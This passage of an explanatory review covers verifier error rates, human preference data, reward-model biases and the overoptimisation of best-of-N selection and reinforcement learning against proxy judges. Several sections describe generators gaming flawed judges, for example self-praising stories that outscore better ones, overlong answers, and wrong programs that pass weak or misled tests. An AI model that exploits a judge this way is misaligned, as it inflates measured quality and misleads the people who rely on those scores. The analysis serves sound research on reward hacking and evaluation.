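Rare answers with very high scores are one reason small trials mislead. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust*, Sarkar and Baichoo (2026) calculate how many answers are needed to rule them out. Suppose about one answer in 700 is wrong but outscores everything else. Such an answer would appear in only 1.5% of ten-sample trials but in about 9% of pools of 64. A developer has to generate thousands of answers to guarantee that a measured accuracy curve up to 64 samples is within about three percentage points of the truth.

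Surprises of this size may be uncommon in practice. Sarkar and Baichoo examined 185 collections of scored answers, and the median accuracy curve came within about three points of its best value by ten samples. That is a reasonable first guess for a new verifier, though we can learn little from it about the unusual verifier that keeps improving with more samples.

### Can a weaker model catch up by sampling more?

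If accepted wrong answers limit what sampling can gain, a weak model may be unable to match a strong one however many answers it draws. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many tests to HumanEval and a similar benchmark called MBPP. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to decide whether a program was correct. They drew 50 programs per MBPP+ problem and, for most models, at least 200 per HumanEval+ problem.

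For each model, they calculated the accuracy it would reach with unlimited samples, which is the average share of its passing programs that are correct. This limit was lower for weaker models. For several, it was below the accuracy that GPT-4o, a strong model in 2024, reached with a single attempt and no verifier, so no amount of sampling with those tests would have let them catch up.

One wrong program passed the original tests because they contained only integers. It was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also rounded them down to integers. The wrong programs that passed were also less readable than the correct ones; for example, they followed the requested naming style less often.

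Much of the difference between models came from coding problems whose tests were poor. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval+ problems and 128 of the 321 MBPP+ problems in the analysis, less than 90% of the passing programs were correct. Better tests on those problems would raise the ceilings. The extended tests can also miss errors, and if they do, the true ceilings are lower than the measured ones.

Iyengar used Stroebl and colleagues' HumanEval data to calculate the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, and found that it rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues had measured the share of passing programs that were wrong, so their result doesn't show that weak models' mistakes are more likely to pass the tests. A strong model's mistakes are more often near misses, such as a program that fails only on an empty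 list, while a weak model's program may not run at all.

Both findings can hold because a strong model makes far fewer mistakes than a weak one. Suppose Vicuna-7B solves 10% of problems and GPT-4o solves 87%, and the tests accept every correct program. Out of 1,000 programs, Vicuna-7B would write 100 correct ones and about 14 wrong ones that pass, so 12% of its passing programs would be wrong. GPT-4o would write 870 correct ones and about 40 wrong ones that pass, so only 4% of its passing programs would be wrong.

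### When a wrong answer is worse than none

The success formula scores both a wrong answer and no answer as zero. In many uses a wrong answer is worse, since a bug that passes the tests may reach customers, while a developer who gets no program can write one. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1, no program a value of 0, and an accepted wrong program a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. They replayed 200 samples per HumanEval problem in 1,000 random orders, always submitting the first program that passed the tests, and varied the maximum number of attempts.

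At a cost of 4, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown, even though computation was free. At high enough costs, the best limit was zero. At low costs, some models, including the Code Llama family, benefited from many more attempts.

Later attempts are worse, even though each sample is independent of the previous ones, because easy problems drop out early. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model based on Llama 3.1 8B, in which easy problems have a solve rate of 87% and hard ones 13%. The tests accept every correct program and 25% of wrong ones.

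| Attempt | Share of unsolved problems that are easy | Share of accepted programs that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 84% |
| 2 | 17% | 58% |
| 3 | 3% | 42% |

"Unsolved" here means that no program has passed yet. If a wrong program carries a penalty of c, another attempt is worthwhile only if the share of accepted programs that are correct exceeds c/(1 + c). With a penalty of 1, this threshold is 50% and it is best to stop after two attempts. With a penalty of 2, it is 67% and one attempt is best. With a penalty of 10, it is 91% and even the first attempt isn't worthwhile.

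These low numbers depend on submitting the first program that passes. More samples can show which problems are hard, because in this model about 90% of programs pass on an easy problem but only 35% on a hard one. A system could draw 20 programs and submit one only if at least 14 pass. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, this policy would score about 0.47 per problem, compared with 0.12 for the best policy that submits the first pass. So extra sampling can still help when the penalty for mistakes is high, if the system uses it to decide when to give no answer. This policy would fail on problems where the tests miss the generator's usual mistake, because most of its wrong programs would pass.

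### How far the limit applies

An exact checker has no such ceiling, because a/s is 1 when f is zero. Rejecting correct answers still lengthens the search. For example, a proof checker that times out on half of all correct proofs doubles the average number of attempts.

Accepted wrong answers matter most at very large sampling budgets, where repeated sampling appears to help most. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a verifier that accepts 1% of wrong answers would accept about a hundred wrong answers for every correct one. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most deployed systems have no sound verifier, so their coverage overstates the accuracy that users get.

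With a scored verifier, a developer can often raise the ceiling by raising the threshold, though this takes more samples. For the earlier problem with a 2% solve rate and a 16% ceiling, a stricter threshold that accepts 30% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones would raise the ceiling to 86%. It would also raise the average number of draws needed to get an acceptance from 8.6 to 143. This works only if scores at the top of the scale still separate correct answers from wrong ones. A developer can't do this with a fixed set of unit tests, because the tests don't distinguish between programs that pass all of them.

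Moving the threshold can also compensate for a change of generator. Iyengar compared wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500 using 19 reward models. At a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with 16 of the 19. When each generator had its own threshold, set to accept 90% of its correct answers, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9, about what chance would give. The larger model's answers had mostly received higher scores, correct and wrong alike. A developer who upgrades the generator should therefore measure the verifier's error rates again.

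Model judges also rejected a much smaller share of wrong answers when the generators were stronger, according to *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The study used 14 open models and GPT-4o as both generators and judges on mathematics, knowledge and reasoning questions. Judges also accepted fewer of the correct answers to hard problems, which lowers the ceiling further where it is already low.

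Filtering can help a weaker generator more than a stronger one if the judge accepts a smaller share of the weaker generator's wrong answers. When GPT-4o filtered the answers of Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B, the accuracy gap between them shrank by 75.7%. In principle, the weaker generator can even end up more accurate. Suppose it solves 40% of problems and the judge accepts 10% of its wrong answers, while the stronger generator solves 60% and the judge accepts 25% of its wrong answers. If the judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both, more sampling can raise accuracy to at most 86% for the weaker generator and 84% for the stronger one.

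This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' finding that some filtered weak models still fell short of an unfiltered strong one. Whether a weaker generator catches up depends on how much more often it errs and how much easier its errors are to detect, so researchers have to test each pair of models with each verifier.

Stroebl and colleagues used tests written by people and left open the effect of model-written tests, which a developer is more likely to have for a new program. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied model-written tests on three programming benchmarks in *Verification Trap*. They added a misleading statement to each task description without changing what a correct program had to do. From each altered description, one model then wrote both 64 programs and the tests for choosing among them.

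With Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on HumanEval+, the system chose a correct program on 85.8% of tasks without the misleading statement and 72.0% with it. Part of the drop occurred because fewer tasks had a correct program among the 64. But the share of tasks where the system chose a wrong program even though a correct one was available also rose, from 4.7% to 12.0%. The model wrote fewer tests that contradicted the false statement, so programs that relied on it passed. For example, if the statement were that lists are always sorted, a model misled by it would be less likely to test an unsorted list.

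The false statements were deliberate, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Even with the original descriptions, the system passed over an available correct program on 4% to 21% of tasks, depending on the model and benchmark. When He and colleagues kept the programs the same and removed the false statement only from the instructions for writing tests, the system made this mistake less often with all three test-writing models. Checks that didn't rely on the false statement also recovered more correct programs than extra samples or extra tests from the original process.

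## Judges trained on human preferences and how often they are wrong

A verifier's mistakes are harder to count for stories, advice and most conversation, because they have no answer key. A preference judge is wrong when its choice differs from what people prefer, but what people prefer is hard to determine because people change their minds and disagree with each other.

### Turning choices into scores

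To collect training data, a developer shows raters a question with two answers and asks which they prefer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that people often find comparing answers much easier than writing an ideal one. The developer then replaces the part of a pretrained language model that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, the answer's score.

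The *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952, connects the scores to the choices. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1.1 and the probability is 75%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. If 75 of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting difference is ln(75/25), or about 1.1.

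The model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change them. These differences add up, so if 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to C, the model puts A 2.2 points above C and predicts that 90% prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared those two. This works only if all the answers lie on one scale that all the raters share.

Other preference judges read both answers together and write "A" or "B", sometimes after writing a comparison. They learn from the same kind of data.

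### Raters who change their minds

The same person can give different verdicts on the same pair. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared answers to questions they had once put to ChatGPT, and ten of them judged 75 pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of the pairs. The figure was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. (The remaining pairs may include some that they now rated as equal.)

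Suppose each rater has a usual favourite in every pair and picks it 80% of the time. Two verdicts from the same rater on the same pair then match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, as in the experiment. A judge that always picked the rater's usual favourite would agree with only 80% of the verdicts, so measuring accuracy against single verdicts can make a good judge look worse than it is.

More data reduces this kind of noise. If five independent verdicts are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time, and with eleven verdicts this rises to 99%. The verdicts don't all have to be on the same pair, because a judge can combine evidence from similar pairs. In the standard theory that Liu and colleagues review, the estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Averages can also be very stable in practice.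 *LLMAdBench* (2026), which collects preferences about advertising in chatbot answers, splits its human verdicts into random halves and gets nearly the same overall preferences from each, with a reliability of about 0.97 out of 1.

However, some inconsistency isn't random. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a rater who had scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions, which looks random. But in a second data set, where people rated how harmful requests were, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the link between consistency and harm scores could be mechanical, since someone who rates nearly everything as very harmful has little room to be inconsistent,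 but averaging over all the raters still gives a different answer from averaging over the consistent ones.

### Raters who want different things

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two large collections of comparisons in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in one collection, MultiPref, and 24% in the other, HelpSteer2. These figures leave out pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference.

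Most of the disagreements came from taste or from questions that were open to interpretation. One person asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the raters had to choose between a 356-word guide and a 53-word reply. In the samples that Zhang and colleagues analysed, length played a part in 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Factual errors and other defects played a part in only 14% and 24%, respectively.

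A Bradley–Terry judge can't represent consistent disagreement between groups of raters. Suppose 60% of verdicts favour the short reply. The best-fitting score difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.4, whether every rater picks the short reply 60% of the time or 60% of raters always pick it and 40% always pick the long one. More data makes the estimate more precise, but it still looks like a slight preference that everyone shares. If a system always returns the higher-scoring reply, the 40% who want the long reply never get it.

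Human preferences may not form a single ranking that a model can learn. Suppose one rater ranks three stories A, B, C, another B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can match all three majority preferences, so the best the model can do is give all three stories the same score.

Judges' scores often imply more certainty than the raters had. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry judges on raters' majority verdicts and tested them on new pairs of responses. When the raters clearly agreed on a favourite, the judges gave the response they scored higher an average probability of 75% to 79% of being the better one. When most raters had called the pair a tie, that average was still 66% to 67%. When the raters were divided, the judges' scores for the two responses differed about as much as when the raters agreed.

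Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. If each option wins about half the time, a kappa of 0.08 means two raters agree on 54% of pairs, and a kappa of 0.41 means they agree on about 70%.

Agreement on literary quality depends heavily on who is reading. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked trained writers and three AI models from 2024 to write short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Kappa for writing quality was 0.41 among 28 readers with graduate training in creative writing, but only 0.08 among 516 general readers. In *RAVEL* (2026), agreement reached 0.71 between pairs of writing experts who scored model-written texts, perhaps because the nine texts for each task differed more clearly in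 quality.

| Raters and task | Kappa | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General readers, quality of literary passages | 0.08 | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
| MultiPref raters, chatbot answers | 0.27 | Zhang and colleagues |
| HelpSteer2 raters, chatbot answers | 0.39 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Trained writers, quality of literary passages | 0.41 | Chakrabarty and colleagues |
| Writing experts, scores for model-written texts | 0.71 | *RAVEL* |

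The tasks and the exact versions of kappa differ, so small gaps between the rows mean little.

Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that when the models worked from a prompt alone, the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages, while the general readers preferred the models'. After the researchers fine-tuned a model on each author's complete works, both groups favoured the AI passages, the general readers by a wider margin. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) offers a clue to why the groups differed. Experts and crowd readers both tended to prefer writing that a model had scored as more novel, but only the crowd also tended to prefer writing with higher scores for how well expressions suited their context. The model was poor at scoring that suitability, so this is weak evidence about the experts. Collecting more comparisons won't settle whose taste a judge should learn, so somebody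 still has to decide.

### Biases that raters share

Averaging raters' judgments doesn't remove a bias that most of them share. Suppose raters in effect add 0.5 points to an answer's score for every extra 100 words, useful or not. An answer that is 0.6 points worse but 200 words longer then comes out 0.4 points ahead, and 60% of raters prefer it, no matter how many more comparisons are collected.

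The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists raters' preference for long answers and for confident ones among the common sources of error in preference data. Flattery could also cause errors if raters prefer praise for a business plan to an honest list of its flaws. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that changes in raters during a session systematically distort many labels, and that the distortion persists in the trained judge.

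A judge can learn a length bias from its training data. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) draws its training pairs from a Reddit forum where people write stories in reply to prompts and readers upvote the ones they like. In about 65% of the pairs, the story with more upvotes was also the longer one. The researchers removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often, which left 43,827 pairs. A small judge they trained on 1.03 million pairs without this step strongly favoured the longer story in most cases, and it was less accurate on a length-balanced test than a judge trained on the 43,827 balanced pairs.

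Upvote counts are also biased toward older stories, which have had more time to collect votes. Fein and colleagues therefore kept only pairs in which the more popular story was also the newer one. A judge trained on 395,000 pairs selected without that rule levelled off at 65% accuracy.

A judge can also have biases that its users don't share. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared pairs of answers in which only one drew on stored facts about the user. With ordinary instructions, users preferred the personalised answer in 39% of pairs and the other in 42%. Existing automatic judges chose the personalised answer substantially more often than users did.

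Earlier studies found that judges also tend to favour a familiar style, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, September 2026) tested whether training strengthens this tendency. The researchers followed two families of open models with seven billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from pretraining, through training to imitate example answers, to preference training. At each stage, the model wrote short stories and judged 200 pairs of stories by the other family. The researchers measured how surprising a story was by the average negative log-probability that a language model gave its tokens.

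Training made the models' stories more predictable but barely changed their judging. Average surprise per token, measured with an untrained model from the other family, fell by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2's stories and by 24% to 25% for Zephyr's. When asked which story was better, no trained judge became as much as one percentage point more likely to pick the more predictable one, by the best estimate. For the pairs that differed most, an increase of up to about five points is still consistent with the data.

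Training did also make the judges favour longer stories and a particular display position more strongly when they were asked which story was more creative. On the same question, the untrained models nearly always preferred a story to the same words in random order, but none of the trained ones did so reliably, and one version of Zephyr chose the scrambled words 87% of the time. Asking which story was "better" avoided this failure.

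The study covers only two small model families and ten writing prompts, and its judges are general models answering a question, not models trained to output preference scores. Preferring predictable stories also isn't always a bias. Nik Khah and Bahreini read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and they also preferred the more predictable story in six. Several of the less predictable stories contained contradictions.

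### Accuracy on creative writing

*Beyond Correctness* (2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests whether judges can recognise good writing when they can't rely on correctness to choose. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts in eight genres. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and the researchers removed those with serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or clear departures from the instructions. Trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators agreed on the better text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths weren't too different.

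The benchmark's results cover 21 judges, all of them models from 2025 or earlier. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Judges | English average | Chinese average | Best English result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained to output a score | 52% | 53% | 63% |
| Three trained to reason before choosing | 67% | 62% | 82% |
| Fourteen general models with a prompt | 55% | 52% | 69% |

The headline result of 82% comes from a single model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B. The other two judges trained to reason scored 57% and 63% in English. The low average for the scoring models also needs some caution, because one of the four, AceMath-7B-RM, specialises in mathematics, and another has almost exactly the same English results in every genre, which suggests a reporting mistake. Length is only loosely controlled too. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the others 840, so a judge that favours longer texts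 could have scored higher as a result.

Accuracy varied widely by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly on 80% of the English poetry pairs (apparently 20 of 25) and 35% of the English script pairs (apparently 8 of 23). With so few pairs, chance could explain much of the gap for one model. But 13 of the 14 prompted models scored below 50% on the scripts. These models may share a preference that the annotators didn't have, although a few unusual pairs could also have lowered all their scores.

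Judges can perform poorly even when readers' preferences aren't arbitrary. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a concept, such as "comic voice", and a second model infer the concept from the labels. People showed moderate to high agreement on 76% of the concepts that the models had trouble conveying.

Judges do much better on LitBench. Its test set has 2,480 pairs of stories that people posted on the Reddit forum from 2023 onwards, balanced for length like the training set. The best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, picked the more popular story in 73% of pairs, and small open models did so in about 60%. Judges trained on the 43,827 older pairs reached 78%, whether they scored each story or named the better one directly. In *UniCreative*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) later trained a judge that first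 writes criteria suited to the prompt. It scored 80.7%, compared with 68.8% for the same Qwen3-8B model before training.

The benchmarks give conflicting results on whether a judge should reason first. Reasoning judges did best on WritingPreferenceBench, but on LitBench, training a judge to write out its reasoning lowered accuracy from 78% to 72%. Training a judge on preferences from the same group of people it has to predict seems to matter more. The trained LitBench judges had learned from earlier votes on the same forum, while the WritingPreferenceBench judges had no training on its annotators' preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a similar gain from training a judge on participants' choices, which let it predict those of new participants 72.8% of the time, compared with about 59% for existing reward models. That is close to the participants' own consistency, since they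 repeated 74% of their strong preferences three days later.

### Why accuracy falls on similar answers

A judge's accuracy depends on the pairs it is tested on. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of answer pairs. Benchmarks tend to use pairs with a clear winner, because their labels are more reliable. LitBench drops pairs whose upvotes differ by less than 25%, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its judge only on pairs where the user called one answer much better. In WritingPreferenceBench, the preferred English texts have an average score of 2.9 out of 3, compared with 1.6 for the others.

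Judging is harder when a system samples many answers from one model, since the answers often resemble each other. Suppose the judge's estimate of the difference in quality between two answers has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The judge picks the better answer 84% of the time if the true difference is 1 point, but only 58% of the time if it is 0.2 points. The similarity can partly offset this problem, because a bias towards long answers does no harm when all the answers are equally long.

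Finding the best of several answers is also harder than choosing between two. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, one of the top judges chose correctly in 70% of pairs, but no judge found the best of four answers more than about 49% of the time. Random guessing would find it 25% of the time.

Fein and colleagues tested their judge on new stories from the same source. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the judge ranked them, and 10 to 13 people compared its top choice with its bottom choice. They preferred the top choice 57% of the time and the bottom one 41%. This is well below 78%, but individual choices are noisier than total upvotes. If these people agreed with each other as little as Chakrabarty and colleagues' general readers did, a judge that picked the usual favourite in 78% of pairs would match only 58% of individual choices.

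Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 73% on the benchmark but did no better than chance on the new stories. Noisy raters can't explain this, because noise pulls a good judge's measured accuracy towards 50% but not all the way. The estimate is rough, with only 40 prompts, but it suggests that a judge can do well on stories by many different people and still be unable to rank stories by a single model.

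## Picking the best of many answers with a preference judge

A judge that usually picks the better of two stories may still be bad at picking the best of a thousand. In best-of-N selection, the top-scoring answer is probably good, but the judge probably also overrates it. As N grows, the winner's *proxy score*, the score the judge gives it, rises on average. Its *true quality*, how much people would value it after careful assessment, may rise more slowly, level off or fall, depending on the kind of mistakes the judge makes.

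### Random errors

Random noise is the least harmful kind of judging error. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the judge's score is the true quality plus an independent normal error with the same standard deviation. This judge ranks 75% of random pairs correctly, about as well as good judges do on LitBench.

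The best of 16 answers is on average 1.77 points above the model's mean, and a perfect judge would always find it. The noisy judge's choice has a proxy score 2.50 points above the mean. Since quality and error vary equally, half of that lead comes from the judge's error, so the answer is only 1.25 points better than the mean. It would beat another random answer from the same model about 83% of the time, compared with 94% for a perfect judge's choice.

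Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for normal errors. If an answer scores s points above average, its expected true quality is above average by

s · V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

where the two V's are the variances of quality and error. More noise makes the fraction smaller but never negative, so more samples always help.

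In this model, if a judge ranks a random pair correctly with probability *a*, it achieves sin(π(*a* − ½)) of a perfect judge's gain, whatever N is. That fraction is 31% for a judge that is right on 60% of pairs, 71% at 75%, and 95% at 90%.

The judge with 75% accuracy needs about 100 answers to match what a perfect judge gets from 16. After that, each gain takes many more answers. Going from 16 to 100 answers adds 0.52 points of true quality, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 adds only 0.43.

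### When the highest scores are mistakes

Now suppose the same judge also scores one answer in a thousand above all the others, even though these answers are 2 points worse than average. They might be stories that end with a paragraph praising themselves. They appear in only 0.2% of random pairs, so the judge's accuracy barely changes and a benchmark of a few thousand pairs wouldn't reveal the problem. The table shows the winner's average true quality, in points above the model's average.

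| Samples | Perfect judge | Judge with random errors | Same judge, also misreading 1 answer in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 1.41 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | −0.42 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | −2.00 |

With 16 samples, the pool contains a misread story 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 samples, the figure is 63%, and the judge always picks a misread story when there is one. True quality peaks at about 70 samples and then falls, even though the proxy score keeps rising. This fall in true quality from selecting harder on the proxy score is called *overoptimisation*. It is worse than the precision ceiling of an accept-or-reject verifier, where extra samples eventually stop helping but do no harm.

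Even errors unrelated to quality can almost eliminate the gain from selection if a few of them are huge. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x points is 1/x². The largest of 10,000 errors is then typically about 100 points and the next largest about 70, so a difference of a point or two in quality hardly ever decides the winner, and the judge is in effect choosing at random. The chosen answer's true quality, on average, still doesn't fall below the model's average, because good and bad answers are equally likely to be overrated. It falls below only if the judge tends to overrate bad answers, as it does with the self-praising stories.

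Quality can also decline without any rare or bizarre answers. Suppose a model's stories average 800 words with a standard deviation of 200, readers like stories of about 1,200 words, and the judge scores longer ones higher. With 4 samples, the winner averages about 1,000 words, which is an improvement. With 27 samples it averages 1,200, which is ideal, and with 10,000 it averages 1,570. Favouring length helps at first because most of the stories are too short, but with enough samples the judge picks overlong stories over ones of the right length. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of this problem, and mention that in other experiments they saw optimised models write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

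### Measuring the decline with a model in place of people

Researchers had often seen overoptimisation before 2022, but measuring it with human raters was expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the raters with a six-billion-parameter preference judge, the "gold" judge, and treated its scores as the truth. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy judges with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then used the proxies to select among answers from a generator with 1.2 billion parameters, and scored the selected answers with the gold judge.

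The gold score first rose and then fell as N increased. To find a formula for the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far selection moves the generator's output, using KL divergence. Rank all the answers the generator could write by proxy score, from u = 0 for the worst to u = 1 for the best. Best-of-N multiplies the probability of an answer at rank u by N·u^(N−1), because any of the N samples can be the winner and the other N − 1 must all rank below it. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

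KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

which is 1.8 nats for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With d defined as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement over a single sample. The coefficient α describes how quickly selection helps at first, and β describes how strongly the judge's errors reduce the gain later. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β), where the improvement is α²/(4β).

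With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4 nats, or about 147 samples.

| Samples | d | Improvement in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Sixteen samples already give 90% of the largest possible improvement, and the curve is very flat around the peak. The best N is very sensitive to the coefficients. If β were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the peak would move from 147 samples to about 1,400. But a developer who stayed at 147 would lose only 4% of the possible improvement, so developers don't need to know the best N precisely. An N that is too small also takes less compute than one that is too large.

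Gao and colleagues chose the formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples. They then ran the experiment up to 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. This is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

Larger proxy judges gave higher peaks, and both coefficients changed smoothly with the judge's size. More training data also helped, although judges trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance whatever their size. Switching to a generator with six billion parameters gave better answers before selection and a smaller gain from it, but the peak came at almost the same KL divergence. The better generator therefore didn't make the judge much easier or harder to overoptimise.

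Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those in the judge's training data. Stronger selection picks more of these answers, and the judge's scores for them are less reliable. Random errors can't explain the fall, because when errors are normally distributed, true quality always rises with the proxy score.

### The same experiment with reinforcement learning

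Gao and colleagues also trained the generator to raise its proxy score, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO. The gold score again rose and then fell, but it followed a slightly different formula:

R = d(α − β log d)

Here the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). The coefficients differ from those for best-of-N, and the formula probably fails for very small d, where its slope becomes infinite.

Reinforcement learning moved the model much further from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, for the same improvement. Best-of-N only chooses among answers the original model writes, whereas training can also change the model in ways that increase the KL divergence without affecting quality. KL divergence is therefore a poor way to compare how strongly the two methods optimise. When Gao and colleagues compared them at the same proxy score, the results were more alike, and reinforcement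 learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

Adding a KL penalty made the model stop moving away from its starting point earlier but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance, so it had about the same effect as ending training sooner. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of collecting new comparisons during training. If the developer trains a new judge k times at equal distances along the way, the final gold score rises by βd log k. The estimate assumes each new judge is as good as the first, which they didn't test.

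### What the gold judge leaves untested

The gold judge is much more consistent than people. It scored all answers on one scale and always preferred the higher-scoring answer, so a proxy judge could in principle copy it perfectly. Proxy judges trained on people's choices could therefore have larger errors, and the peak might come at a different N.

The gold and proxy judges are also all GPT-3 models, so they probably share some mistakes. If both overrate long answers, the experiment counts extra length as an improvement in quality. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up captures only the difference between the two judges, and that a difference between the gold judge and what people want could cause further overoptimisation.

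One of their examples shows this second difference. The question is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy judge picked the right answer, a sponge, which the gold judge scored 0.48. With 100 samples it picked a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34, and with 30,000 it picked a sentence about potholes that let water in and damage vehicles. The gold judge scored the pothole answer 0.55, so by the experiment's measure it was better than the sponge.

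The example also shows that results for a single question are irregular. The gold score rose, fell and rose again, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

### What best-of-N can guarantee

The formula describes one set of experiments, but later work has tried to establish what best-of-N can guarantee for any generator and judge, given only the judge's accuracy on the generator's ordinary answers. The factor N·u^(N−1) is at most N, so best-of-N can make a given answer at most N times as likely as before. If the judge is badly wrong about some rare type of answer, that type can become up to N times as common among the selected answers.

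Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use this to bound the loss. Let ε² be the judge's average squared error on ordinary answers. On the winners, the average squared error can be up to N times as large, so the typical error can reach ε√N. More samples also have a benefit, because they make it more likely that the pool contains a really good answer. To measure this, Huang and colleagues compare best-of-N with a hypothetical better model. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-N falls short of the better model by at most

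C/N + ε√N

where C is the average, over the better model's answers, of how many times as likely it is to write them as the generator is.

For example, if C is 10 and ε is 0.02, the bound is 0.50 for 25 samples, 0.30 for 100 and 0.43 for 400. It is lowest at 100 samples, so that is the best choice. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the loss itself, not just the bound, grows as ε√N. They also found that on GSM8K, selection with an open reward model called OASST first raised several generators' accuracy and then lowered it as the number of samples grew.

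They proved that best-of-N can fall short of the best possible method even with the best choice of N. In the worst case, its loss shrinks in proportion to ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's loss shrinks in proportion to ε. If ε is 0.001, the losses are about 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants. They also proposed an alternative that achieves the smaller loss by limiting how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. Its guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

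Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, defend best-of-N, the simpler method. They point out that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, who included Block, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat the alternative, or needed fewer samples for the same result. They also argue that the theory was wrong to measure the judge's squared error. Preference data record only which answer won, so the size of the judge's scores has little meaning. For example, doubling every score changes the squared error but not which answer best-of-N selects.

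They therefore measure the judge by the share of random pairs it misranks. They measure the result by its *win rate*, how often the selected answer beats a random answer from the original model. By these measures, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, so no other way of sampling and scoring answers can guarantee a much better win rate. But too large an N can lower the win rate. They also describe a simple variant that avoids this by returning a random answer from the top-scoring fraction of the pool.

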